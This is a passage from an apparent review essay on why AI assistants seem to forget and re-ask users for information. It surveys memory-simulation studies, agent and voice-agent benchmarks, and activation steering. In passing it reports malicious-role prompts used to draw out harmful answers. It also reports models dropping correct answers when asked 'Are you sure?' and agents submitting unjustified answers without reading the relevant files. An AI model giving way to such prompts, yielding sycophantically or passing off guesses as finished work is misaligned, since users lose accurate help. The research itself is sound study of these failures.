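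An earlier study that Milička and colleagues cite tested both models on false-belief tasks without asking them to play anyone. GPT-4 solved 90% and GPT-3.5 solved 35%. So when GPT-4 failed while playing younger children, it was doing worse than it could. GPT-3.5's failures are harder to interpret, because it failed most of the tasks even without a character to play.

These results don't show that the default assistant also performs below the model's ability. The prompts in this study made it clear that the speaker was a small child, and nobody tells an assistant that it has a poor memory. The children GPT-4 simulated were also sometimes too accurate for their age, especially when the only clue to their age was the real conversation, although their language still became more complex with age in those trials. An implied character may therefore affect how a model speaks more reliably than it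 limits what the model can do, and any forgetfulness in the assistant character would have to be implied.

The errors weren't memory errors either. The natural wrong answer to the Maxi question is the drawer, and a child who gives it has followed the story through the mother's move. Researchers have to test recall directly to show that a character can lower it.

### Asking for a human memory

Wang and colleagues did this in May 2026. They wanted models that could stand in for human users, for instance as practice students for an AI tutor, and a model that remembers every word of a lesson doesn't behave like a real student. They gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, two Llama models and five versions of Qwen3. The tasks included digit span, reverse digit span, n-back, recognising repeated words, tracking who had moved to which city, retelling a story,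 and answering questions about passages, maps and crafting recipes.

People could no longer see the material when they answered, but the models still had it in their context. This gave the models a large advantage, and the experiment tested whether an instruction could make them give it up.

Each model worked under three sets of instructions. The first only described the task. The second also told the model it was simulating a human participant and described the constraints people faced, such as a time limit or text that disappeared. The third added that it should behave as realistically as possible and remember that "humans have limited memory and therefore sometimes make mistakes". In a fourth condition, the model had to answer from a small store of notes instead of the original text.

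The table shows the longest string of digits that some of the models could repeat. The test stopped at 20 digits, and people averaged 6.88.

| Model | Task only | Human participant | Human with limited memory | Four-entry store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20 | 20 | 20 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning off | 20 | 20 | 13.3 | 8 |
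| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 20 | 19.8 | 4.3 | 9 |

All nine models repeated 20 digits when they had only the task instructions, and five still did so every time after the reminder about limited memory. The reasoning version of Qwen3 30B changed most, dropping below the human average. The reminder also cut its score on recognising repeated words from 100 to 56, compared with 34 for people. The non-reasoning version of the same size barely changed on either task. A model that reasons in writing can plan its mistakes before it answers, which might explain the difference. But on digit span, Qwen3 8B forgot about as often with its reasoning on as with it off, so written reasoning can't be necessary for a model to forget.

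To compare models with people overall, Wang and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance between their scores:

W = ∫ |F_people(t) − F_model(t)| dt

human-likeness = 1 − W / (range of possible scores)

F(t) is the share of participants, or of a model's runs, that scored t or less. If every participant scored 7 on a scale from 0 to 20 and a model always scored 20, W would be 13 and human-likeness would be 1 − 13/20 = 0.35. The reminder about limited memory raised average human-likeness across the ten tasks by 0.012 for GPT-5.4 and left it unchanged for Claude Opus 4.6.

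Retelling a story was the exception. Wang and colleagues measured how similar each retelling was to the original, and people averaged 0.60. With the reminder, GPT-5.4 dropped from 0.94 to 0.78, and Qwen3 8B with reasoning dropped from 1.00 to 0.60. The paper's text gives the change in GPT-5.4's human-likeness as −0.16, but the results table gives +0.159. The table must be right, because GPT-5.4's score moved towards the human average. The table shows a positive change for all nine models, though only 0.002 for Claude Opus 4.6.

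Retelling may be the exception because it gives the model a choice about how to answer. A person who has read a story usually gives the gist in their own words, and a model can imitate that without getting anything wrong. In the digit test, it can only imitate forgetting by giving wrong digits. The similarity score drops whether a retelling rephrases the story or leaves things out, so we can't tell from the score how much of the change came from imitating forgetting and how much from telling the story more loosely.

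### Playing a person sometimes helped

Some models did better when told to act as a person. In the task about who lives where, GPT-5.4's score rose from 8.8 to 10.0 out of 10 when the instructions mentioned limited memory. Qwen3-Next 80B rose from 6.6 to 9.9. The reasoning version of Qwen3 30B rose from 4.6, below the human average of 6.8, to 7.9. On n-back, Llama 3.3 70B improved from 32% to 62% when told to act as a human participant, and to 70% when told to act as one with limited memory.

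These gains could mean that the default assistant character was holding the model back, but Wang and colleagues also changed the wording of the tasks. In the task about cities, the new wording warned that each sentence would disappear before the next, which could prompt a model to keep better track of who had moved. The n-back wording changed less, mostly from "you" to "the human", so the role may have mattered more there. Even so, 32% is so low that Llama probably misinterpreted the task or the answer format. Hu and Lewis had found that an earlier 70B Llama was almost perfect at 2-back when given a worked example.

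The paper describes all the models as having near-perfect memory in all ten tasks, but its results include several exceptions. In the most extreme one, the version of Qwen3 30B without reasoning scored 0% on n-back under all three sets of instructions. The same model scored 85% with the four-entry store, which held only its own notes, so difficulty finding the letters doesn't explain the zero.

Wang and colleagues also put the full results of five human participants, including their mistakes, in GPT-5.4's prompt and tested it on digit span and word recognition. Results from the task being tested made the model more human-like than any instruction had, but results from the other task left it close to its default behaviour.

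GPT-5.4 seems to have copied the kind of mistake it saw in the examples rather than written as a person with a poor memory, since such a person should have had a poor memory in both tasks. Five transcripts affect a model much less than post-training does, so this result doesn't rule out a forgetful character instilled by training. But it shows that a model can imitate mistakes on one memory test without becoming forgetful in general.

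### Forgetting by losing the text

The four-entry store produced much more human-like scores. Wang and colleagues based it on Cowan's estimate that people can hold about four chunks. The model reads the material and writes notes into at most four labelled slots, which it can overwrite or delete. The software then calls the model again with only the notes and the question. The store raised human-likeness, averaged over the ten tasks, by 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.117 for GPT-5.4 and 0.263 for Qwen3 8B with reasoning. For GPT-5.4 and Qwen3 8B with reasoning, the researchers also tried an ordinary short summary, and the results were less human-like than with the slots.

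This success doesn't show that a character can forget. The model can't retrieve the digits it didn't write down because they are no longer in its context when it answers, just as details can be lost when a chat service summarises a long conversation. The model's instructions can affect what it writes down, but not whether it can retrieve the rest afterwards.

The instructions for the store told the model to behave like an imperfect human, to group items in chunks of one to three, and never to pack a long run of items into one slot. Four slots of three digits hold 12, but Claude Opus 4.6 recalled 20 digits and GPT-5.4 recalled 19, so they can't have kept to three digits per slot. They were apparently better at preserving digits than at following instructions that would have made them lose some.

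### Where simulated errors fall

In the digit task, Wang and colleagues found that a model could get as many answers wrong as people do and still make different kinds of mistakes. People's wrong answers had the right number of digits 55% of the time, compared with 87% for models given the reminder about limited memory. These models typically repeated the whole string with one or two wrong digits in the middle. Models with the four-entry store often gave the beginning correctly and then stopped.

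People's errors also come in runs. After people got one digit wrong, they got the next one wrong 71% of the time. For models, the figure was 56% with only the reminder and 94% with the store, so their errors were less clustered than people's with the reminder and more clustered with the store.

A follow-up research note, *Can we reproduce specific human error modes with LM user simulators?*, tests whether a model with the four-entry store makes the same mistake as a particular person on the same string. It uses the original study's human digit-span data, limited to strings of two to seven digits. The 119 test strings contained 517 digits, and people got 52 of them wrong, including 15 they left out by stopping early. At each of those 52 places, a model got credit only for typing the same wrong digit or stopping where the person had stopped.

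Qwen3-Next 80B with the store matched 4 of the 52 errors, and random digits matched 3. A much simpler program without a language model matched 7. It used decision trees trained on other strings from the same experiment, with information such as the digit's position and what the person had typed just before. With so few errors, the differences could easily be chance, as the research note acknowledges. Qwen also differed from the person at about 43 of the 465 places where the person had been right.

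The note doesn't report how often two people make the same slip on the same string. If they rarely do, even a perfect simulation of an average person would match few of the 52. So the low match rate alone can't show that the model's forgetting is unlike a person's, though the differences in length and in runs of errors suggest that it is.

Wang and colleagues tried a more practical comparison with invented biographies. They wrote several versions of each, for example with harder vocabulary or repeated key facts. Then 100 people each read one version and answered questions from memory. The researchers tested whether models could identify which of two texts people had remembered better. The best, Llama 3 8B with the four-entry store, beat guessing by about 15 percentage points. The store didn't help all the models consistently, so reproducing how much people forget is only of limited help in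 predicting what they forget.

### Changing the character through activations

An instruction to be forgetful changes both the character and the task. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a way to change the character without changing the prompt. They worked with three open-weights models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from lawyer to ghost, while answering 240 questions chosen to bring out differences of personality. With five prompts per role, that gave 1,200 answers for each. They kept the answers in which the model stayed in the role and averaged the activations over the words of those answers. They also recorded the model answering the same questions as itself, and defined the axis as a difference:

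v = average activation as the default assistant − average activation across the roles

The researchers steered each model by adding a multiple of v to its activations at every token or subtracting one. Subtracting some of v, which steers a model away from the assistant, made the models more willing to take on other identities. When playing an economist, Qwen normally said that Alibaba had developed it, but with this steering it said it had been born in São Paulo. Adding v made all three models less likely to go along with prompts that gave them a malicious role to draw out harmful answers.

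Lu and colleagues also developed a gentler method called activation capping, which acts only when the model moves too far from the assistant:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation vector, ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h points towards the assistant, and τ is the lowest value allowed. Suppose v has length one and τ is 5. If ⟨h, v⟩ is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and brings the value up to 5. The researchers set τ near the typical value for the default assistant and applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

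The cap reduced harmful answers to the malicious-role prompts by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks, which covered following instructions, general knowledge, school maths and emotional intelligence. Some settings improved scores slightly. None of the benchmarks is a memory test. The result also can't show that ability is independent of character, because a model answering a maths question is probably already close to the default assistant, so the cap has little to change. To find out whether the assistant character affects recall, researchers would have to move the model away from it during a memory test, which Lu and colleagues didn't do. They did find that strong steering away from the assistant made the text worse in general, so a drop in recall under strong steering could just mean that the steering had damaged the model.

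Their description of the default assistant is more useful here. For each model, they compared the assistant's activations with those for 240 personality traits. Gemma's assistant was closest to traits such as "methodical" and "conscientious", and "disorganized" was among the furthest. For Qwen, "meticulous" was among the closest traits. For Llama, the roles least similar to the assistant included "procrastinator" and "fool". Nothing in these lists suggests that the default character is absent-minded, although some experts are.

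The models could also have drifted into a more scatterbrained character as a conversation went on. Lu and colleagues tested for drift in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models moved a long way from the assistant character in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, but stayed close to it when helping with code or writing and when answering practical how-to questions. They would probably stay close to it in a conversation about a dinner menu too, so if a character explains why a model asks about allergies again, it is probably the default assistant.

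### A speaker who forgets and a speaker who checks

If a model can still repeat 20 digits after being reminded that people forget, it seems unlikely that it forgets a nut allergy while planning a dinner because it is imitating people. The reminder described the limit to imitate, and nothing in the dinner task does. Base models have no assistant character but still make lure errors, so models can make memory errors for other reasons.

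A defender of the character view can reply that post-training affects a model more deeply than a sentence in a prompt does. Marks and colleagues give a supporting example. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it wrote in its reasoning that this was correct, told the user that it was incorrect, then apologised and reversed itself. They attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "No" to yes-or-no questions about simple arithmetic. Their best guess is that the network has learned two conflicting things about the Assistant: that it is knowledgeable and that it says no to such questions, perhaps because they look like trick questions. The model gave the wrong answer without being asked to, even though the right one was already in its context. A habit of asking about allergies could override the sentence about nuts in the same way.

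This reply works less well for a habit of forgetting. Developers reward accurate answers in post-training, which should make models worse at playing forgetful people. Milička and colleagues cite an experiment in which recent GPT models playing human participants were unrealistically accurate, while older ones were not. The researchers who ran it attributed this to post-training. Post-training could also explain why Claude Opus 4.6 preserved all 20 digits when instructed to let some go. But if post-training is strong enough to override a direct request to forget, it should also have removed most forgetting from the default character.

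Asking again is different because training for accuracy gives no reason to remove it. Raters might even approve of an assistant that confirms an allergy it already has on record, as the conscientious caterer does. The memory tests couldn't detect this habit because the correct answers were digits, words and cities, so a model that replied with a question would have got the item wrong. Wang and colleagues' results are therefore evidence against the assistant imitating poor recall, but they provide very little evidence about whether it remembers and asks anyway.

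## Forgetting and re-asking in conversations and agent work

Studies of whole conversations are a better place than memory tests to look for re-asking, though users lump several different behaviours together as forgetting.

### Four behaviours and one good habit

In the dinner conversation, the assistant might re-ask at turn nine whether anyone has an allergy. It might contradict an earlier fact by saying that all the guests can eat nuts. If the user had said "no nuts in anything", it might ignore that instruction and propose an almond cake. Or it might say that it doesn't recall anyone mentioning allergies.

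Of these behaviours, only re-asking is something a careful speaker with a perfect memory might still do. When the assistant says "I don't recall", it is making a claim about itself, and such claims are unreliable. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, replaced earlier assistant replies in some conversations with unrelated text and had GPT-5.2 continue. In one case the model told the user that its earlier replies had gone wrong and apologised for them, although it had written none of that text. It had constructed a plausible account of its own past from the context, and an assistant could produce "I don't recall" in the same way.

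Asking twice can also be good practice. An airline agent reads a booking back before changing it because a mistake would be expensive. Let p be the chance that the recorded information is wrong or out of date, L the loss from acting on it if so, and c the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile when

p × L > c

If the record has a 1% chance of being wrong and a mistake would waste an hour, a check is worth up to 36 seconds of the user's time. A mistake about a nut allergy could do far more harm than wasting an hour, so even a tiny chance of error justifies a question.

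The wording of a repeated question can suggest whether the assistant still has the earlier answer. "You mentioned a nut allergy. Is there anything else?" uses that answer, while "Does anyone have allergies?" shows no sign of it. But leaving the answer out doesn't prove that the assistant forgot it. Nurses who have a patient's date of birth on file still ask the patient to state it, because people agree too easily with what is read out to them.

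### How often do assistants ask again?

The most direct measurement of re-asking involves an old chatbot, BlenderBot. Mai and Carson-Berndsen (2023), in *I already said that! Degenerating redundant questions in open-domain dialogue systems*, counted a question as redundant if the user had already provided the answer. BlenderBot's rate of redundant questions was 27.2%, and combining three methods reduced it to 8.7%.

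Negative training, the first of these, changes the model's weights to make redundant questions less probable. The other two work on the output: a decoding method changes how the software picks words from the model's probabilities, and a classifier can flag redundant questions for the software to reject. The 8.7% is for all three together, so it doesn't measure the retraining's separate contribution. If the output methods produced most of the improvement, BlenderBot still tended to generate the same questions, but users didn't see them.

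Even a large effect of retraining would not prove that the questions were a habit of speech, because training can also improve how a model uses earlier answers. Chatbots of that generation also took in much less text at once than current assistants do, so in longer chats the user's answer may have been missing from the context.

Evidence on current models comes mainly from agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools such as file readers and calendars. Wan, Xu and Zhao (2026), in *EA-Bench*, gave nine models 63 office tasks and a simulated user whom they could question. They also wrote 169 altered versions of the tasks, which left out information, added irrelevant material, contained contradictions or combined these problems. For the easier tasks, they compared the number of facts an agent requested, Q, with the smallest number that would settle the right output:

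E = Q − I

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table for six and forgets to give the time. The agent needs one missing fact to make the booking, so I is 1. An agent that asks for both the time and the number of guests has an E of +1, while one that guesses the time has an E of −1. If an agent asks for the same fact again at a later step, the second request adds to Q and would raise the score.

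On the 33 easier tasks, with complete instructions, eight of the nine models requested an average of 0.0 facts per task, to one decimal place, and the ninth, Astra, requested 0.2. The eight still averaged 0.0 with irrelevant material added.

Asking too little was a much bigger problem. In the mildest version with information missing, Astra requested 1.0 fact per task and the other models between 0.2 and 0.6. Failed attempts had a negative average E for all nine models. In 22.7% of successes on altered easy tasks, the agent reached the right outcome without obtaining the information that would have justified it. On the harder tasks, eight of the models requested nothing under any conditions, although most did so badly that they may never have reached the point where a question would have helped.

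Assistants almost never asked needless questions when the instructions were complete, which is evidence against a general habit of asking questions to seem careful. But these tasks begin with a full set of instructions and files, whereas the nut allergy comes up in passing and then seven turns go by. An agent in EA-Bench also has to call a special tool to ask the user anything, while a chat assistant can just end its reply with a question. Assistants could therefore still have the habit in chat, even if they don't show it in office work.

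### Phone calls

Voice agents are closer to ordinary conversation. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 voice systems with a simulated caller in 213 scenarios, such as rebooking a flight, with five calls per scenario. Seven of the systems chained together a speech recogniser that transcribes the caller's words, a language model that writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser that reads it out.

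In a chain of speech recogniser, language model and synthesiser, errors at either end can make the model look forgetful. If the recogniser mistranscribes a confirmation code, the model never receives the right one, which is another form of missing text. Across the seven chains, accuracy in transcribing codes, names and other key details correlated very strongly with completing the caller's task (r = 0.93). One synthesiser dropped the K from flight number SK915 in three consecutive turns, so the caller would have heard the wrong flight number even if the model had written it correctly every time.

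One EVA-Bench score comes close to measuring what users complain about. A judge model rates whether the agent avoids repeating itself, retains what the caller said and moves the call towards a solution. The systems averaged between about 0.39 and 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score isn't a rate of re-asking, because an agent also loses marks for stalling or backtracking.

Two of the chains used the same speech recogniser but different language models and speech synthesisers. The chain with GPT-5.4 scored 0.74, and the one with GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.43. The judge reads the text the model wrote, so the synthesisers shouldn't matter much. The gap probably reflects the language models. However, only 66% of the GPT-5.4 calls finished properly, compared with about 90% of the GPT-5.4 mini calls. The GPT-5.4 calls that failed often did so because the agent went silent. A call that ends early leaves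 less time to repeat a question.

Bogavelli and colleagues also divided up the variation in these scores for four systems. Differences between repeated calls in the same scenario accounted for 54–59% of it, differences between scenarios for only 4–21%, and the judge for the rest. Much therefore depends on how a particular call goes, which could be affected by a misheard word, different phrasing by the caller, or an early mistake by the agent that carries through the rest of the call. If the calls were overflowing a memory of fixed size, the scenarios with the most to remember should instead fail nearly every time.

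Even two human raters agreed only moderately on whether a call had made acceptable progress (a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They may have disagreed partly because some repetition is legitimate. The instructions for the simulated airline passengers limit them to two or three details at a time, so an agent that requests four has to ask again for the rest.

An agent that avoids repeating itself can also ask too few questions. Judges found at least one policy violation in 61% of the calls, and a common kind was changing a record without first asking for the caller's explicit permission.

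### Reading the history without acting on it

A model might be able to read the user's earlier answer in its context but not treat it as a reason to ask about something else. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, tested this on 11 instruction-tuned, open-weights models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

They simulated interviews about controversial topics, such as whether schools should give up uniforms. At each step, the software offered the model seven views that the interviewee might hold. For each view h, the researchers measured the probability that the model would answer "Yes" when asked whether it was worth pursuing:

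s(h) = P("Yes" | h, the goal of the interview, the history)

The software picked the view with the highest score and randomly set whether the interviewee confirmed it. The history listed the views already raised on the same topic and marked each as confirmed or not. The prompt also included a statement that repeated information was less valuable. The researchers left this statement out of a second, neutral version.

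The table shows average scores for views that closely resembled one the interviewee had already confirmed. A model that avoids repetition should score these views much lower when given the history.

| Model | Neutral, no history | Neutral, with history | Instructed, no history | Instructed, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
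| Ministral 3 8B | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.71 |

The history made almost no difference to any of the five with the neutral prompt, but it made a large difference to the three bigger ones with the instruction. The choices changed too. Qwen2.5 14B picked 21% of these repetitive views without the history and 4% with it. For Llama 3.3 70B, the share fell from 22% to 3%. Several small models hardly changed, and Phi-4 mini, with about 4 billion parameters, picked more of them with the history (47%) than without it (34%).

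Retrieval can't be the main problem in the bigger models. They had the same weights and the same history under both prompts, and they used the history once the prompt gave them a reason to. Qwen2.5 14B even scored views the interviewee had confirmed lower (0.26) than similar views that had come up without being confirmed (0.65), which is sensible because an unconfirmed answer leaves more to find out.

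The neutral result looks more like task misunderstanding than a character pretending to forget. Nobody had told the model that the interviewer wanted new information, and a view the interviewee has already expressed can still be worth pursuing in the sense of being relevant. The smaller models, by contrast, had both the instruction and the history and still didn't discount repeats, so they may lack the ability to combine the two.

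The experiment did not test conversation, because the models only gave a probability for one word and never wrote a question. A model that rates an old topic as worth pursuing might still not ask about it in a real interview. But the result suggests a simple remedy to try with larger models, which is to tell them not to ask for what the user has already said.

### Holding on to an early answer

Models can also do badly in long conversations because they rely too much on their own earlier replies. Philippe Laban and colleagues set up such conversations in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* by taking complete instructions and revealing them a piece at a time. A simple maths problem might become four messages. The user first asks how many bread rolls to buy for a dinner, then says that there are eight guests, then that each guest will eat two rolls, and finally that there are already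 five in the freezer. The right answer is 11. A model that answers after the second message has to guess how many rolls each guest will eat. If it guesses one and answers 8, it may later subtract the five frozen rolls from its earlier answer and say 3.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues describe the result as a substantial drop in performance across 15 leading models, compared with when the models received the whole instruction at once. Laban and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to models making assumptions about missing details and attempting final solutions too early.

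To test whether the early replies caused the drop in accuracy, Huang, Choshen and colleagues reran the maths conversations, replacing every earlier assistant reply with a short placeholder and keeping the user's messages. Accuracy partly recovered. In the original runs of the problems that models now got right, a model had often invented a detail early on and carried it through several turns, or had repeated a flawed argument until it concluded that the problem was impossible.

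In this kind of failure, the user's facts are still in the context. All the messages about guests and rolls were there both times, and the model did better after losing some text because it had been relying too much on its own earlier answer of 8. Hu and Lewis found something similar in the n-back task, where putting wrong answers into a model's history led it to give more wrong answers of the same kind.

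This error belongs with the learned failures, as a failure to use information rather than to find it. The model tries to solve the problem but gives too much weight to a bad piece of evidence. It isn't posing as a forgetful speaker, because then it would be able to use the right information and would choose to write like someone who doesn't. A defender of the character view could answer that people also stand by what they've said, and that the assistant may have picked up this stubbornness from them. That's possible, and it would make the character partly responsible for the error, but the error still wouldn't be an imitation of forgetting.

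The recovery was only partial, so the remaining loss must have another cause. The user's facts were still spread over several messages, and a model may be worse at combining them than at reading them in one paragraph.

Revealing an instruction in pieces is an artificial way to talk, so Huang, Choshen and colleagues also used real chatbot conversations. A judge model checked 729 replies by GPT-5.2 in 150 of these conversations for material wrongly carried over from earlier replies. It flagged 14.3% of the replies and 39.3% of the conversations. In one example, a user asked for code that used a method called UMAP and later asked for t-SNE instead. The new code kept a UMAP setting, which caused a bug.

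The most common type was overriding the user's latest request in favour of the earlier reply. One user asked Qwen3 4B to reflect on a piece of code, and the model wrote another version of the code. Fading memory doesn't explain this well, because it would lose the oldest text first, and the ignored instruction was in the newest message.

The researchers then checked whether long contexts in general were the cause. For the three main types, they replaced the earlier replies with equally long passages from Wikipedia or random code and generated new replies. The judge no longer flagged any of the 96 cases. However, the judge was looking for material carried over from earlier replies, and an unrelated Wikipedia passage contains none. The control therefore shows that the earlier replies supplied the errors, but it can't rule out that length affects how easily a model picks them up.

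Deleting an assistant's replies removes information it may need later. If a user asks for citations and then says that the second one doesn't work, the model needs to see the list it gave. In the dinner conversation, the assistant would lose its suggested menus and its earlier question about allergies. Without that question, a short reply like "just nuts" might be hard to interpret.

### Giving up a right answer

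Users also complain that an assistant contradicts what it said a moment ago. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, studied this as conversational repair. Linguists use this term for how speakers deal with trouble in a conversation, such as by asking what someone meant or correcting a misunderstanding.

Researchers gave five models 2,511 maths problems with an answer and 2,600 without one, usually because something was missing. After each reply, the user challenged the model. In one version, the user only asked "Are you sure?" In another, the user repeated the model's answer and asked whether it was correct. In the third, the user asked whether the answer shouldn't be 36, a number the researchers chose because it was never right.

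GPT-4o kept at least 99% of its correct answers to the solvable problems, whichever challenge it got. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 98% and Phi-4 at least 97%. The 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 kept only 57% after "Are you sure?" It also corrected about two-thirds of its wrong answers, but it had so few of them that its accuracy still fell from 95% to about 57%.

"Are you sure?" contains no information about the problem. The problem and the model's correct solution were both still in the context when the model changed its answer, so forgetting does not explain the change. The model seems to have taken the question as a sign that it had made a mistake. The scoring program may exaggerate the effect, since it looked for a final answer in a special format and could have marked a plain "yes, I'm sure" as wrong.

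GPT-4o kept more than 70% of its wrong answers under the same challenge that made another model abandon correct ones. All five models are transformers, so these differences are more likely to come from training than from a limit that all transformers share.

The unsolvable problems test whether models ask for missing information, as an attentive person would. Four of the models replied appropriately to only 40–45% of these problems, and DeepSeek to 18%. In the other cases they mostly gave an answer anyway, though they often detected that something was wrong. According to an automatic classifier that was right about 75% of the time, Claude mentioned the trouble in 70% of its wrong answers and Phi-4 in 42%.

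A model that mentions a missing number and then answers as if it had one has detected the gap but failed to act on it. The instructions may have encouraged this, since Lachenmaier and colleagues told the models to put a final answer in a box, and following that format requires something to put there. Still, this behavior is very different from asking questions out of politeness.

### Agents that look twice

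An agent's version of re-asking is rereading a file. This takes time and money, and it looks absent-minded to someone watching the log. The rule for confirmation also applies here, and it usually favours rereading because opening a file takes so little time or money.

Suppose a programming agent read a settings file at step 5 and is about to edit it at step 30. If there is a 5% chance that a colleague or one of the agent's own scripts has changed the file since then, and a bad edit would take 20 minutes to repair, the expected loss from not rereading the file is one minute, while opening it takes a few seconds. A signed contract that the user supplied at the start won't have changed, so rereading it needs a different justification.

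There are other possible reasons for the second read. The product may have dropped the contract from the context by summarising the early steps or removing old tool results to save room, so the agent has to open it again. If the contract is still there but 100,000 tokens back, a fresh copy may help a model that retrieves distant text poorly, and the second read would be a sensible response to a real weakness in the weights. An observer who saw only the repeated read couldn't tell whether the agent was compensating for that weakness or repeating a step out of habit.

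The number of tool calls is therefore a poor measure of forgetting. In EA-Bench, agents made 14% to 72% more tool calls on the altered versions of the easy tasks, depending on the model. Kimi K3 averaged 11.7 calls with complete instructions and between 15.5 and 26 when the tasks contained irrelevant material, depending on how much there was. GPT-5.5 went from 8.5 to between 11 and 12.5. These figures come from different sets of tasks, so the comparison is rough. Wan and colleagues also found that irrelevant material had little effect on whether agents completed the task. Many of the extra calls could come from agents opening irrelevant files for the first time, which better memory would not have prevented.

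On the hard tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash used an average of 99 of its 100 permitted actions and came last. Astra came first with about 16 tool calls when instructions were complete. Gemini may have been rereading the same files or trying one failed approach after another. Only the logs could show which, and only if they recorded whether each file had changed and whether the earlier copy was still in the context.

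Wan and colleagues attribute the unjustified successes partly to agents that submitted an answer without reading all the relevant files. If one of these guesses had been wrong, the user might have accused the agent of forgetting a document it had never opened.

An agent might also cut corners because it expects its context window to fill up. It could stop early, skip a check or write a hasty summary with plenty of room left. The agent would have misjudged how soon the window would fill, but everything it had read would still be available to it. In EA-Bench, some failed attempts used fewer tool calls than the task required. Worry about space is one possible reason, but an agent that thought it had finished would leave the same record.

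When the product summarises a long conversation, the effect depends on which part it shortens. Huang, Choshen and colleagues compared full histories with histories in which a one-sentence summary replaced each assistant reply and the user's messages stayed unchanged. They tested four models, from Qwen3 4B to GPT-5.2, and had GPT-5 judge the replies. Models often did better with the summaries than with the full history, apparently because models with the full text tended to repeat their earlier replies. With summaries, the median reply was about 25% shorter.

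Keeping only the latest exchange often worked about as well as keeping everything, partly because many messages don't depend on earlier ones. A model classified 36.4% of the users' later messages as self-contained. But even when the average result is good, the assistant can fail on a question that depends on turn two. If it kept only the latest exchange, the assistant at turn nine would have no record of the nut allergy, whereas with the summaries it would still have the user's own sentence about nuts.

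### Does post-training reward asking?

If re-asking is a habit of the assistant character, the assistant must have learned to ask. Post-training is the obvious source, but the evidence for this is suggestive at best.

Lachenmaier and colleagues review earlier work on clarifying questions. Madge and colleagues (2025) found that language models generally ask more of them than people do. People weigh the effort of asking, and they usually stop trying to clarify something after one or two attempts. Chen and colleagues (2024) found that models ask more and more questions as a conversation goes on, even though there should be less left to find out. The increase could come from a habit of asking, but it could also come from the model getting worse at finding earlier answers as the text grows, or from the conversation moving on to more complicated matters.

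According to the same review, users prefer specific questions that take account of the context, while models by default often ask generic ones that miss the actual problem. The user is also more likely to have already answered a generic question. "Do you have any dietary requirements?" suits almost any conversation about dinner, so a model can produce it without using the second turn. If raters reward such questions without checking whether the user has already answered them, training will reinforce re-asking.

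But raters could just as easily discourage questions. A rater comparing two replies may prefer the one that gets on with the task, because a good question only helps in later turns. That would fit Laban and colleagues' observation that models attempt a full solution before they have all the facts, as well as the guesses in EA-Bench and the answers to unsolvable maths problems. Huang, Choshen and colleagues suggest that developers move towards training on whole conversations to avoid the decline over many turns. In principle, the reward could then reflect whether a question saved the user trouble or wasted their time.

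Models trained for different products may also have learned different habits of asking questions. A developer who trains a model for office work has reason to discourage interruptions, while one who trains a companion chatbot has reason to keep the user talking. Neither Wan and colleagues nor De Lima and Yang compare a base model with the assistant made from it, so their results don't show whether post-training raised or lowered the tendency to ask. A high rate of questions could have come from the human conversations in pre-training, where people ask each other things they have already been told.

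## Experiments that could separate the explanations

An assistant that asks again about the nut allergy writes the same question whichever of the five explanations is true. The explanations predict different results if someone reruns the conversation with one thing changed, and the table lists those predictions for eight such tests. The first column shows in brackets what researchers have tried a similar test on. None of those trials involved re-asking by a current assistant.

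| Test | Missing text | Architectural limit | Learned retrieval failure | Character habit | Task misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log the exact context (tried on memory software) | Allergy absent | Allergy present | Allergy present | Allergy present | Allergy present |
| Branch and recall (tried on facts that models left unused) | Wrong answer | Wrong answer | Wrong answer, or right only because the question is a cue | Right answer | Right answer |
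| Vary distance, number and similarity (tried on lists) | Questions jump where the software cuts text | Every model of the design fails past the same point | Recall falls and questions rise | Questions may rise, recall holds | Depends on how clear the request is |
| Compare base and post-trained models (tried on pairs of facts) | No difference on the same text | Both fail | Either or both recall badly | Both recall, the post-trained one asks more | The one that misreads the request asks more |
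| Change the character (prompts tried on recall, steering not tried on memory) | Recall stays wrong | Recall stays wrong | Recall hardly changes | Questions change, recall doesn't | Changes only if the new wording clarifies the request |
| Raise the cost of asking (not tried) | Fewer questions, more nuts in menus | Fewer questions, more nuts in menus | Fewer questions, more nuts in menus | Fewer questions, no nuts in menus | Menus for the wrong party |
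| Fine-tune on style (not tried) | Fewer questions, more nuts in menus | Fewer questions, more nuts in menus | Fewer questions, more nuts in menus | Fewer questions on new tasks, no nuts in menus | The misreading remains |
| Probe and intervene (tried on n-back letters) | No trace of the allergy | No trace the network could use | Weak or unused trace, and strengthening it stops the question | Clear trace, and strengthening it changes little | Clear trace, tied to a different party |

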